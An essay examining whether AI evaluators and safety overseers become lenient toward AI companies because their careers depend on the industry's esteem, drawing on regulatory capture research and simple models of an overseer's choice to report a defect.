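# Does AI oversight weaken when overseers depend on the esteem of the AI industry?

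## What reputational dependence is, and who oversees AI companies

Oversight of an AI company means checking how it builds, tests and releases its systems, then reporting or acting on the findings. Company directors, outside organisations that test AI models, and governments share this work. The people who know the technology well enough to oversee it often belong to one professional community, whose members hire, cite, fund and befriend one another across companies, nonprofits and government. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit. The question is whether overseers who depend on that community's good opinion go easier on the companies in it, and if so by how much.

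Suppose an evaluator near the end of an assessment finds that a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents missed several cases of misbehaviour. The evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive, and her main conclusions don't depend on the finding. Two of her friends built the monitoring system, and the company is one of the few places where she could do the research she most wants to do next. Nobody has asked her to leave the finding out. She can report it, soften it, or decide that the evidence is slightly too weak to include, in which case readers won't know about the finding.

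Decisions like hers do come up. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions may have been right on the merits, since any careful author drops weak and marginal claims. But an outsider can't tell how much the relationships influenced them.

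### What counts as reputational dependence

METR was describing the needs of an organisation, but the evaluator in the example also has a personal reason for caution. Reputational dependence means that someone's career and standing rest mainly on what one group thinks of them. The word "mainly" is needed because nearly everyone cares somewhat about the opinion of colleagues. A law professor who assesses AI companies may like the engineers she meets and want them to like her, but her promotion depends on other law professors. They are a second audience, a group outside the industry whose good opinion also advances her career. The evaluator in the example has no second audience.

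Several other ties can bias an overseer's judgement, and they call for different remedies. The most obvious is a financial stake, since an evaluator who owns shares in a company loses money if a bad report lowers the share price. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should avoid holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Fees are a financial tie too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators inside it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. A consultant on that contract might not care what AI researchers think of her and still have a reason to keep the client happy.

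A bribe requires a deal, but not necessarily money. An executive who promises an evaluator a job on condition that the report clears the model is offering a bribe. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. Reputational dependence involves no offer or condition, so a rule against such deals doesn't address it.

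Reliance on a company for access is easy to confuse with reputational dependence. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that companies give access to their private models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator with no friends in the industry and no wish to work there would still face this pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker to describe the same pressure: researchers who need a company's infrastructure have a reason to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. Refusing company money doesn't remove the pressure. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens to run their models.

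An overseer may also agree with a company because she sincerely thinks it is right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The agreement could simply be correct. The disagreement is only modest evidence that METR was judging each point on its merits, since a lenient reviewer might also concede the large point and dispute a smaller one. Agreement differs from dependence if the overseer would have written the same thing had her friends and her next job been outside the AI industry.

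One person can have most of these ties at once. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) invents a man named Andy who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father had also been invited to invest in the company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. He worries that a critical report would lose him both the job and any chance to evaluate the company again, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. His sister's shares give him a family financial stake, and he depends on the company for access to do future evaluations. The job is something he hopes for, and would become a bribe if his sister made it conditional on the report. Without any of these ties, he would presumably still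 want his sister and former colleagues to think well of him, which is a reputational tie.

Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes the question of whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who is only negotiating for a job can truthfully answer no, and Bak-Coleman cites an assessment in which an evaluator did so.

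### Selection, incentive and socialisation

An overseer may become lenient through selection, incentive or socialisation. Selection affects who takes the job. People who find the industry's account of its risks persuasive may be more likely to apply, and companies may be more likely to choose them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. Incentive comes from what overseers hope to gain, such as a job, a co-authorship or an invitation. Socialisation changes what they believe. After a year of sharing lunch and office space with a company's staff, an overseer may adopt the company's way of framing a risk.

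Suppose a study found, to use invented numbers, that evaluators who later join AI companies report four serious problems per assessment, while those who never join report six. If the incentive of a future job explains the gap, a cooling-off period, during which former evaluators may not work for the companies they assessed, should close much of it. If instead people who think the risks are overblown both report fewer problems and find company jobs attractive, a cooling-off period would not change what they report, and it may drive away some good applicants. Recruiting from other fields, or no longer letting the company choose its evaluator, would do more. If the gap comes from socialisation, shorter postings and regular contact with people outside the industry are more promising. A gap of two problems is equally consistent with all three explanations, so a study that measures only the gap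 cannot show which remedy would work.

Better data could separate selection, incentive and socialisation. Selection should show in a recruit's first assessments. Incentive should change the same person's work when a job prospect opens or closes, for instance when a company freezes hiring. That change could be towards toughness if companies like to hire people who have shown they can find problems. Socialisation should build up slowly with exposure to the industry and affect even people who never intend to join a company.

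Selection and socialisation both produce overseers who believe what they write, so asking them whether they feel pressure will reveal little. We therefore need to ask not only the counterfactual about friends and jobs, but also whether a different, equally competent person would have written something else.

### What weaker oversight would look like

Leniency has to be inferred from what overseers produce. Fewer findings are the easiest sign to count, but they are easy to misread because a safer company also yields fewer findings.

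Softer wording is harder to catch, since detecting it usually takes an earlier draft. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They state that Anthropic made no redactions, that the edits they made after its feedback were minor, and that no conclusion changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers can't verify it without the drafts.

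An overseer can also narrow the scope of its work, as METR did when it steered away from comparing companies. But companies limit that scope too. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and researchers often share a single access point that caps how much they can run. A thin report may therefore reflect limited access rather than leniency.

Delay matters because a finding that arrives after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it. In the extreme case, nothing is disclosed at all. In METR's pilot, any company could withdraw without public notice any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, so a reader of the finished report cannot know whether a fifth company started and then left.

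If a report leaves something out, readers can't tell from the text whether the company removed it or the evaluator never wrote it. Later terms reduced this problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least attribute those gaps to the company.

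An independent measure of how many problems there were to find would help most. Restaurant inspectors can return to the same kitchen and compare their findings, but AI overseers mostly lack an equivalent. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while on METR's staff, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. When the method leaves so much to judgement, it can be hard to tell a lenient judgement from a reasonable one, perhaps even for the person making it.

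### Independence in fact and in appearance

Professional rules require financial auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if no tie influences her judgement, and in appearance if an informed outsider would see no good reason to doubt that she is independent in fact. The rules require both because nobody can inspect an auditor's mind.

AI evaluators do poorly by the second standard. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and that METR would probably have to recuse itself under such rules. Open Philanthropy, a large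 grant-maker in the same community, has faced the same problem. Its conflict-of-interest policy acknowledged that its grant investigators often have close ties to other funders and grantees, and asked them to deal with "actual, potential, or perceived" conflicts.

The appearance of a conflict of interest does not prove that an overseer is lenient. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. An overseer with no ties can also be weak, through laziness or ignorance. Appearances still matter in AI, more than they would if the evidence were public. When a company redacts most of what an evaluator relied on, her known ties are among the few things outsiders can use to decide whether to believe her. Disclosing those ties helps outsiders decide, but it does not change the ties.

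### The three kinds of overseer

A safety board is a board, board committee or trust with formal responsibility for safety at an AI company. Its members can in principle ask management for anything the company knows, but in practice they depend heavily on what management prepares for them. This is one reason to want direct, unfiltered contact between evaluators and boards, which the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories ask for. A safety board's powers depend on the company's charter. A full board can usually replace the chief executive, so it can stop a release if it is willing to go that far, but a committee may only be able to advise.

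Outside evaluators, such as METR, see what a company agrees to show them. Their access can be as limited as a few days of rate-limited queries to a model, or as broad as the employee-like access that Anthropic began giving an embedded METR team in October 2026. Evaluators cannot compel a company to do anything, and SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Their power comes from publishing, subject to any veto or redaction rights the company has kept.

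Government bodies range from institutes that test models to regulators that enforce laws. Regulators with statutory powers can demand documents and impose fines, but much government oversight of AI has no statutory backing. The White House framework that Curi described in September 2026 was voluntary. Access also varies between governments. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten AI safety institutes. They found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute contributed tasks and translations but had no documented model runs of its own. Governments may gain stronger powers. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. AI evaluators would conduct these audits, so much the same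 professional community would still make the judgements.

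## The view that dependence on industry esteem weakens oversight

Mandatory audits would give AI evaluators more power over companies, but the evaluators would still care what the same people think of them. On one view, that is enough to weaken their work. The argument has four premises:

1. Overseers care about their standing.
2. One professional community, which includes the staff of AI companies, supplies most of that standing.
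3. Overseers lose standing in that community when they criticise its companies.
4. No other group rewards criticism enough to make up the loss.

If all four premises are true, criticising a company tends to leave an overseer worse off, so overseers will leave some true criticism unsaid. How much depends on how far each premise holds. Honest overseers could still publish many unwelcome findings, because oversight weakens even if the expected loss changes only some close decisions.

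### Identity, status and friendship

The fullest account of why standing matters comes from finance. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tried to explain why US agencies generally adopted the positions that banks favoured in the two decades before the 2008 crisis. The hope of a better-paid job could explain part of this, but he argued that regulators are also more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social networks. He called this cultural capture, in which an industry gets its way without paying regulators or promising them anything.

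Much of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments. When researchers sort people into arbitrary groups, the participants give more money to members of their own group and punish them less. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but only if they often shared shifts. The cashiers resemble overseers more closely than the experimental participants do, because they were doing their real jobs in front of people they would meet again. But a cashier who speeds up gives up very little, so the study is weak evidence of how an evaluator would treat a dangerous defect.

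Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive mistook an employee of the institution's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Many overseers could earn more in industry and chose public-spirited work instead, but interest groups can offer influence and recognition as easily as money. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, doubts that indifference to money is much protection against capture. He imagines two schemes for dealing with banks that are too big to fail. One solves the problem at great cost to the banks, and the other solves part of it cheaply. An economist who wants only fame will back the cheaper one, because if she backed the full solution, people would call her unrealistic, banks would not invite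 her to their conferences, and referees who favour the industry's approach would probably reject her papers.

Some evidence suggests that whole agencies respond to damaged reputations. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026) describes a misconduct scandal at the SEC, the US securities regulator. Fewer than 1 percent of its staff were involved, and the misconduct had no obvious connection to their competence at enforcement, but the scandal measurably affected the agency's investigations and enforcement actions. This supports the premise that overseers care about their standing, but it complicates the rest of the argument. The scandal presumably embarrassed the SEC in front of politicians and the public, so the securities industry was not the only audience that mattered to it.

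### Whose opinion counts

Zingales thinks the regulated firms are most regulators' only real audience. A single taxpayer gains almost nothing by following a regulator's decisions and sensibly ignores them. The firms follow every decision, so they supply most of the feedback on whether a regulator is any good. A regulator's skills are also specific to the industry, so her best job prospects tend to be there.

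AI may be an extreme case. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is almost entirely inside the companies that regulators would oversee. If so, many of the people who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one work for the companies being evaluated.

But overseers can belong to the same community as an industry's staff without sharing the industry's aims. Kwak gives the US Environmental Protection Agency as a counterexample. People who apply to work there often have strong views about protecting the environment, and they see standing up to polluters as part of the job. Many AI evaluators similarly entered their field because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe.

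Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, offer some support for this objection. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, and none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance, though I would not read much into that. In seven interviews, experts raised concerns about the influence of technical prestige or social standing, including politicians' wish to be close to "the cool tech CEO." Wei and colleagues also considered AI auditors vulnerable to cultural capture, because auditors and industry staff speak at the same events.

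No general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, so the experts had few regulators to observe.

A sense of mission can also coexist with close ties to industry. Kwak quotes an employee of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling as saying that almost all the inspectors in one Louisiana office had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with company staff all their lives. AI evaluators may have both the environmental regulator's sense of mission and the drilling inspector's friendships. It isn't obvious which would influence them more when a finding is embarrassing but uncertain.

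Some people dispute that the AI safety field is insular. One reader of a critical article in Transformer, an AI publication, pointed out that most scholars at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences. That widens their audience but may not make them much less dependent on the industry's esteem, because company researchers are prominent at those conferences too. Wei and colleagues note that industry funding can help companies influence decisions there.

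### The price of criticism

In 2005 the finance scholar Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. The Fed's vice chair, Donald Kohn, and a former Treasury secretary, Larry Summers, strongly criticised him, and Fed policy did not change. In January 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* called Rajan "Unpopular (But Prescient)" in a headline that Kwak cites. Rajan already had a high reputation when he spoke, but a junior economist with the same doubts might have watched the reaction and kept quiet, and we would have no record of those doubts.

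Zingales looked for this kind of pressure in his own profession by examining research on executive pay. He took the 150 most downloaded pre-2008 papers on the subject from an online archive, dropped a few surveys, and classified the rest from their abstracts. About 15% concluded that pay levels were justified or too low, and 21% that they were too high. Compared with the rest of the sample, papers defending pay levels were significantly more likely to appear in the top economics journals, and papers attacking them were significantly less likely to. Papers defending pay levels also collected more citations than other papers with similar numbers of downloads.

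He then looked at a panel of senior economists. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive is paid more than he or she adds to the firm's value.

These results fit a profession that rewards business-friendly conclusions, but they don't show that any economist changed a conclusion to get the reward. Companies may invite economists onto their boards who already think executives deserve their pay. Zingales accepts this possibility, but replies that economists would still have a reason to tilt their views if friendly views led to board seats. He also classified the papers himself, knowing what he was testing for. The finance journals showed no significant bias, which is odd if closeness to industry is the cause. He suggests this is because these journals decide on papers faster, which gives editors less power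 over authors.

The premise that critics lose standing may be the weakest of the four when applied to AI. A researcher who shows that a company's safety test doesn't work has a publishable result, and she may impress the company's safety team. Von Knebel cites studies in which industry often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months after METR had criticised one of its risk reports, and a company that wanted to punish criticism would probably have chosen someone else.

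These examples don't rule out a narrower version of the premise. The community could admire a sound technical finding and still dislike claims that rest on partial evidence or cast doubt on a colleague's judgement. Overseers often have to make both kinds of claim.

Even if critics lose esteem within the industry, they could gain it from another group. Zingales thinks that economists who write for the general public, such as Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, are less likely to be influenced by business, though they could start catering to the many readers who want criticism of business. AI evaluators can find a similar audience among journalists and legislators, who are interested in what goes wrong at AI companies. But outsiders often can't judge a technical criticism when it first appears, so much of the credit comes only after events prove the critic right.

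### A model of one overseer's decision

The economics paper *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) models a related problem, in which public-spirited officials make inefficient decisions to keep interest groups quiet because they want to avoid criticism. As Zingales explains the idea, a regulator who wrongly rules against an industry can expect the industry to expose the mistake, but people are less likely to notice a mistake in the industry's favour.

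The published version of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* tested this on the state commissions that regulate US utilities. Longer terms of office went with more frequent rate reviews and lower household electricity bills. An earlier version, *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behaviour*, reasons that regulators on short contracts need to impress the job market, and that firms publicise the quality of decisions they dislike. If regulators mainly grew closer to firms the longer they served, longer terms should go with higher bills, so the result suggests that concern for reputation mattered more than familiarity in this industry. However, states with longer terms may differ in other ways.

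A simpler model shows how an AI overseer might weigh two audiences when she suspects a defect in a company's system and must decide whether to report it.

- *a* is the weight she puts on the industry's esteem, and 1 − *a* is the weight she puts on everyone else's.
- *L* is the esteem she loses with the industry if she reports.
- *p* is the probability that someone later confirms the defect.
- *G* is the esteem she gains with outsiders if she reported a defect that someone later confirms.
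- *S* is the esteem she loses with outsiders if she kept silent about it.

Reporting is worth (1 − *a*)*pG* − *aL* to her, and silence is worth −(1 − *a*)*pS*. She therefore reports if

(1 − *a*) *p* (*G* + *S*) > *aL*

The left side is the advantage that reporting gives her with outsiders, and the right side is what she loses with the industry. Solving for *a*, her weight on industry esteem, shows that she reports if *a* is below *p*(*G* + *S*) / [*L* + *p*(*G* + *S*)].

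Nobody has measured these quantities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Let *L* = 10, *G* + *S* = 26 and *p* = 0.3. Then *p*(*G* + *S*) is 7.8, and the switch from reporting to silence comes at *a* = 7.8 / 17.8, or about 0.44. Suppose two overseers have the same evidence, and the company has offered neither of them anything. The one with *a* = 0.8 compares an advantage of 0.2 × 7.8 = 1.56 with a cost of 8, and keeps silent. The one with *a* = 0.4 compares an advantage of 4.68 with a cost of 4, and reports.

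With these numbers, the overseer at *a* = 0.8 would keep silent even about a defect that someone was certain to confirm, since 0.2 × 26 is only 5.2. That seems too pessimistic, partly because the model leaves out conscience. Suppose that doing her duty is worth 3 to her. She now reports the certain defect, because 8.2 is more than 8. At *p* = 0.3 the total is only 4.56, so she still keeps silent. A moderate sense of duty may therefore be enough only when the evidence is clear.

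### Ambiguous evidence and late harm

The switching point varies widely with the strength of the evidence and the response of outsiders. In every row of this table, *L* is 10 and conscience has no weight.

| Case | *p* | *G* + *S* | She reports if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 26 | 0.44 |
| Strong evidence | 0.9 | 26 | 0.70 |
| Weak evidence | 0.1 | 26 | 0.21 |
| Harm shows late, so she counts outsiders' response at half | 0.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
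| Nobody can discover her silence (taking *S* as 16) | 0.3 | 10 | 0.23 |

The overseer with *a* = 0.4 reports in the starting case but stays silent in the last three. Late harm matters because she feels the industry's displeasure now, while outsiders may respond after she has changed jobs. In Zingales's banking example, the cheap scheme fails many years later, and everyone blames the politicians who carried it out, while the economist keeps her reputation for having done something. Hidden silence matters because outsiders can't punish an omission they don't know about.

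If this view is right, leniency should be worst where the evidence is ambiguous and the harm appears late. An evaluator who finds a prompt that reliably defeats a company's safeguards will probably report it even if she depends on the industry's esteem, because anyone can repeat the test. Her dependence should have more effect on broad judgements, such as whether a model would undermine human control in situations that nobody has tested.

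Kwak makes a similar prediction for a different reason. The more complex an issue is, he argues, the more regulators rely on signals such as how much they trust the person making the argument. Such trust would change the overseer's estimate of *p*, whereas the model so far has changed only how she acts on that estimate. Suppose that a friend at the company tells the overseer with *a* = 0.4 that the suspicious result is probably harmless, and her estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The advantage of reporting drops to 3.12, less than the 4 she would lose by reporting, so she keeps silent. She may sincerely believe that the evidence was too weak, and her friend may be right.

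That last possibility makes the view hard to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak recalled that the hard part of his research was telling cultural capture apart from ideology. Bank regulators might have favoured deregulation because academic finance seemed to support it, or because deregulatory presidents had appointed their bosses. He later conceded, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. He argues that cultural capture probably contributed, and that rules aimed only at bribery and similar practices would miss it.

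Silence about weak evidence isn't always a failure of oversight, either. At *p* = 0.3, seven out of ten suspected defects would never be confirmed. Outsiders may also punish false alarms. If the overseer loses 10 points with outsiders for an unconfirmed report, her expected advantage with them falls from 7.8 to 0.8, and she reports only if *a* is below about 0.07, so even a fairly independent overseer would keep quiet. Whether that is good depends on how bad the defect would be. She can wait to report a possible cosmetic fault, but whoever decides on release should probably hear about a 30% chance that a company can't detect sabotage by its own model.

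A test of this view should compare overseers who depend on the industry with equally skilled overseers who don't. If the view is right, the two groups should differ little on clear defects and more on ambiguous ones. Finding only that AI evaluators are cautious about ambiguous evidence would show little, because independent evaluators have reasons for caution too.

### Separating evaluators from companies

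Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. He thinks concern for standing has already distorted the field. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most AI policy organisations act as if persuasion were the main constraint, and so care a great deal about respectability. He has also set three conditions that evaluators must meet to count as independent of AI companies.

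Evaluators and AI companies should have different cultures. Otherwise evaluators will share the companies' biases, worry about the same failures and run the same tests. Their social circles should not overlap too much, or evaluators will feel they must make their assessments look reasonable to friends at the companies. Their career prospects should not overlap, or criticising a company could directly damage an evaluator's career. Alfour says the leading evaluation organisations meet none of these conditions. He is not neutral, since he urges people who fund evaluations to consider supporting ControlAI or similar campaigns instead.

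His conditions match different parts of the model. A separate culture would protect the overseer's estimate of *p* from assumptions she shares with the company. Separate social circles would reduce *L*, because fewer of the people she disappoints would be friends. A separate career would lower *a*, if she could build one elsewhere.

The conditions can occur separately. A former company engineer with a permanent university post might keep her old friends and many of her old assumptions, but her next promotion would no longer depend on the industry. A young evaluator from another field might lack those friends and assumptions but still hope for a company job. Alfour would object to both appointments, but on this model the engineer might be more willing than the evaluator to report an ambiguous defect.

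If von Knebel is right about where the expertise is, a strict rule requiring all three conditions would exclude many of the people best able to judge whether a suspicious result is a real defect. An evaluator with no friends in the industry and no hope of working there would risk little by reporting what she found, but she might find less.

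## The view that insiders make better overseers

People who defend close ties between overseers and industry often begin by claiming that only insiders can tell what is wrong. Some add that overseers who hope for an industry job work harder, because companies hire people who are visibly good. A third argument is that overseers put their professional reputation at stake and lose it if their work proves careless or servile. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two are false, so each needs to be tested separately.

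### Noticing the defect

In a hypothetical example, a former company engineer notices 80% of the subtle defects in a system and reports 60% of those. An evaluator with no industry ties notices 40% and reports 95% of those. The public would learn of 48% of the defects from the engineer and 38% from the evaluator. The engineer remains the better overseer unless she reports less than 47.5% of the defects she notices.

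The engineer's knowledge gives her no advantage in spotting obvious defects. It helps most in subtle cases, but those are also the ambiguous ones, where dependence on the industry is most likely to keep her quiet. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Research on corporate fraud gives the claim some support. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators as well as investors, auditors and the SEC. This is partly because employees, industry regulators and analysts pick up relevant information in their normal work, while short sellers, lawyers and securities regulators have to search for it in a mass of other information.

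The sample cannot include fraud that insiders noticed and kept quiet. Regulators also learn about firms by dealing with them every day, which they can do without having worked for one or hoping to. Some of what people credit to industry ties may therefore come from regular exposure to good information.

Researchers could test this claim in AI by planting known defects in a model and asking former company staff and equally skilled outsiders to find them. This would measure which defects each group notices, but not whether they would publish what they found.

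### Working to impress a future employer

According to the schooling hypothesis, overseers who want industry jobs work harder and enforce more, to show or build expertise. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) gave this hypothesis a theoretical basis. In its model, the skills a regulator builds to qualify for an industry job can also make her better at regulating, and she may regulate more aggressively to signal those skills to the firm.

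Che also argues, more surprisingly, that even the chance of a corrupt bargain can be useful. A regulator must find something before she can sell her silence about it, so the prospect of a bargain makes her monitor harder. Because bargains sometimes fall through, some of what she finds comes out anyway.

In this model, the signal is meant for the firm, so the firm has to be able to recognise good work. That seems plausible for AI companies, which know their own systems. But an evaluator could impress a company just as well by describing a defect privately and leaving it out of her report, which would earn her credit without embarrassing anyone. The schooling hypothesis therefore explains why she would look for defects, but it explains why she would publish them only if publishing helps impress the company.

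Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, also reached a favourable conclusion about revolving doors, by modelling utility regulation as a repeated game between managers and regulators. In this model, firms have little incentive to invest if both sides serve fixed terms that end together. This may be because neither side can reward or punish the other once the terms are over, so promises about the future are worth little. Staggered terms and revolving doors can improve the firms' performance, as long as each side responds to past outcomes.

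In Salant's model, the two sides need to observe outcomes, but nobody has to judge the regulator's talent. An AI company might similarly share embarrassing internal results with an evaluator if both expect to deal with each other for years. The model supports cooperation, but two parties can also cooperate at the public's expense.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows how the prospect of a job can make experts lenient. In its model, one long-lived firm faces a succession of experts who each serve briefly. Policymakers approve the firm's product unless an expert produces evidence of danger, so an expert can help the firm just by withholding evidence. The firm can't sign a contract to reward her, but it can hire her afterwards. Because the hiring is public, while a bribe would be secret, the next expert will see that the firm rewards leniency.

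This works only if the firm is patient and the interaction is repeated, whereas Che considers a single interaction. AI oversight looks more like the repeated case, because a handful of companies deal repeatedly with a handful of evaluators. But what future evaluators learn depends on whom the companies hire. If a company regularly hired its toughest critics, future evaluators would learn that being tough improves their chances of being hired.

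De Chiara and Schwarz suggest closing the revolving door only to experts who reported no evidence of danger. This would still reward experts for finding problems, but it would also penalise honest experts who had nothing to find. Their basic model assumes that experts can't fabricate evidence, but an AI evaluator could earn the reward without fabricating anything, by presenting a marginal result as a serious one. Tests of the schooling hypothesis in other industries have found signs of both greater effort and capture.

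### Reputation as a bond

The classic argument that reputation disciplines people is about company managers. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, asked why large corporations work when their shareholders don't run them. Shareholders spread their money across many firms, so few have much reason to watch any one of them. But future employers judge managers by how their firms perform, so a manager who shirks today earns less later.

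Fama applied the same reasoning to overseers. He described outside directors as "professional referees" whose labour market sets their price according to how well they referee. Outside auditors, he added, earn their reputation largely by resisting pressure to serve one group, such as management, at another's expense. On this account, an auditor who goes easy on a client damages the reputation her business depends on.

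The discipline is complete only if employers are unsure how good someone is and so have to infer it from performance. They must also interpret that performance sensibly, and later changes in pay must be large enough to offset what the person gained by shirking.

Fama's formal example shows how this could happen. Measured performance is true ability, which drifts over time, plus random noise. Employers set pay by giving the latest result a weight of 1 − *φ*, the one before it *φ*(1 − *φ*), the one before that *φ*²(1 − *φ*), and so on. *φ* lies between 0 and 1, and is closer to 1 when performance is noisier. The weights add up to 1, so if the interest rate is zero, every result eventually counts in full toward pay.

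After *n* years, pay reflects a share 1 − *φ*ⁿ of a bad result. After five years, that share is 97% if *φ* is 0.5 but only 41% if *φ* is 0.9, and in the second case someone who then leaves the field avoids the other 59%. So concern for reputation should be a weak incentive for an overseer when it is hard to tell good work from luck.

Career concerns can also discipline people more than necessary. Fama observed that the quality of one article may matter more to a young economist's career than to the publisher. A young AI evaluator might likewise lose more from one careless report than anyone else does. So even if young evaluators are the most dependent on the industry, they may also be the most afraid of doing bad work.

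In Fama's account, the observers are employers in general, and the stock market helps them by continually repricing the firm. AI evaluations have no comparable measure of their value.

Dyck and colleagues' fraud research also bears on whether overseers profit from being tough. It found that reputational incentives to expose fraud were generally weak, except for journalists in large cases. Auditors and analysts seemed to gain little, and employees seemed to lose, according to the conclusion quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010). These findings test the reward for speaking up better than they test the bond, because an auditor who gains little by exposing a fraud might still lose a great deal by missing one. To test the bond, we would need to know what happens to overseers after others discover that they missed or softened something.

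Even a well-functioning labour market may reward the wrong reputation. *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2014) presents a model in which directors who want more board seats may seek a reputation for being friendly to shareholders or to management. Which reputation helps them more depends on how well companies are governed overall, so in the model, concern for reputation makes strong governance systems stronger and weak ones weaker. Lel and Miller (2015), in an empirical paper with the same main title, found that a shareholder-friendly reputation helps directors win seats in countries with strong corporate governance.

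Overseers who care only about looking competent may also avoid disagreeing with a respected company. *Media with reputational concerns* (Sheen, 2019) models a news outlet that has no political bias and faces no government pressure, but wants voters to think it competent. The outlet usually endorses the government's decisions even when its own information contradicts them. If the outlet and the government disagree, voters know that at least one is wrong, and those who think well of the government will suspect the outlet.

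A similar numerical example shows how large the effect could be for an AI evaluator. Suppose a company's judgements are right 90% of the time, and readers think a new evaluator is equally likely to be strong, meaning right 80% of the time, or weak, meaning right 40% of the time. Assume also that she reports honestly, that her errors are independent of the company's, and that there are so many ways to be wrong that the two agree only when both are right. Agreeing with the company then raises readers' estimate of the probability that she is strong from 50% to 67%, while disagreeing lowers it to about 30%, so she has an obvious temptation to agree.

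In Sheen's model, the outlet reports truthfully only if voters think the government is fairly incompetent and are likely to learn the truth from another source. The first condition seems hard to meet for the leading AI companies, because they employ many of the people readers consider most expert.

### Adding respect to the reporting model

The earlier model of an overseer's decision gave the industry only one response to criticism, displeasure worth *L*. The insider view suggests a second. Let *R* be the respect that the industry grants a critic whom later evidence proves right. The expected cost of reporting, in industry esteem, falls from *L* to *L* − *pR*, where *p* is still the probability that someone confirms the defect. She reports if

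(1 − *a*) *p* (*G* + *S*) > *a* (*L* − *pR*)

As before, *a* is the weight she puts on the industry's esteem, and *G* + *S* is what outsiders' opinion adds to the incentive to report a defect that someone later confirms. The bond belongs in the same term. If the industry would also think less of her for keeping quiet about a defect that later came out, *R* can include that loss.

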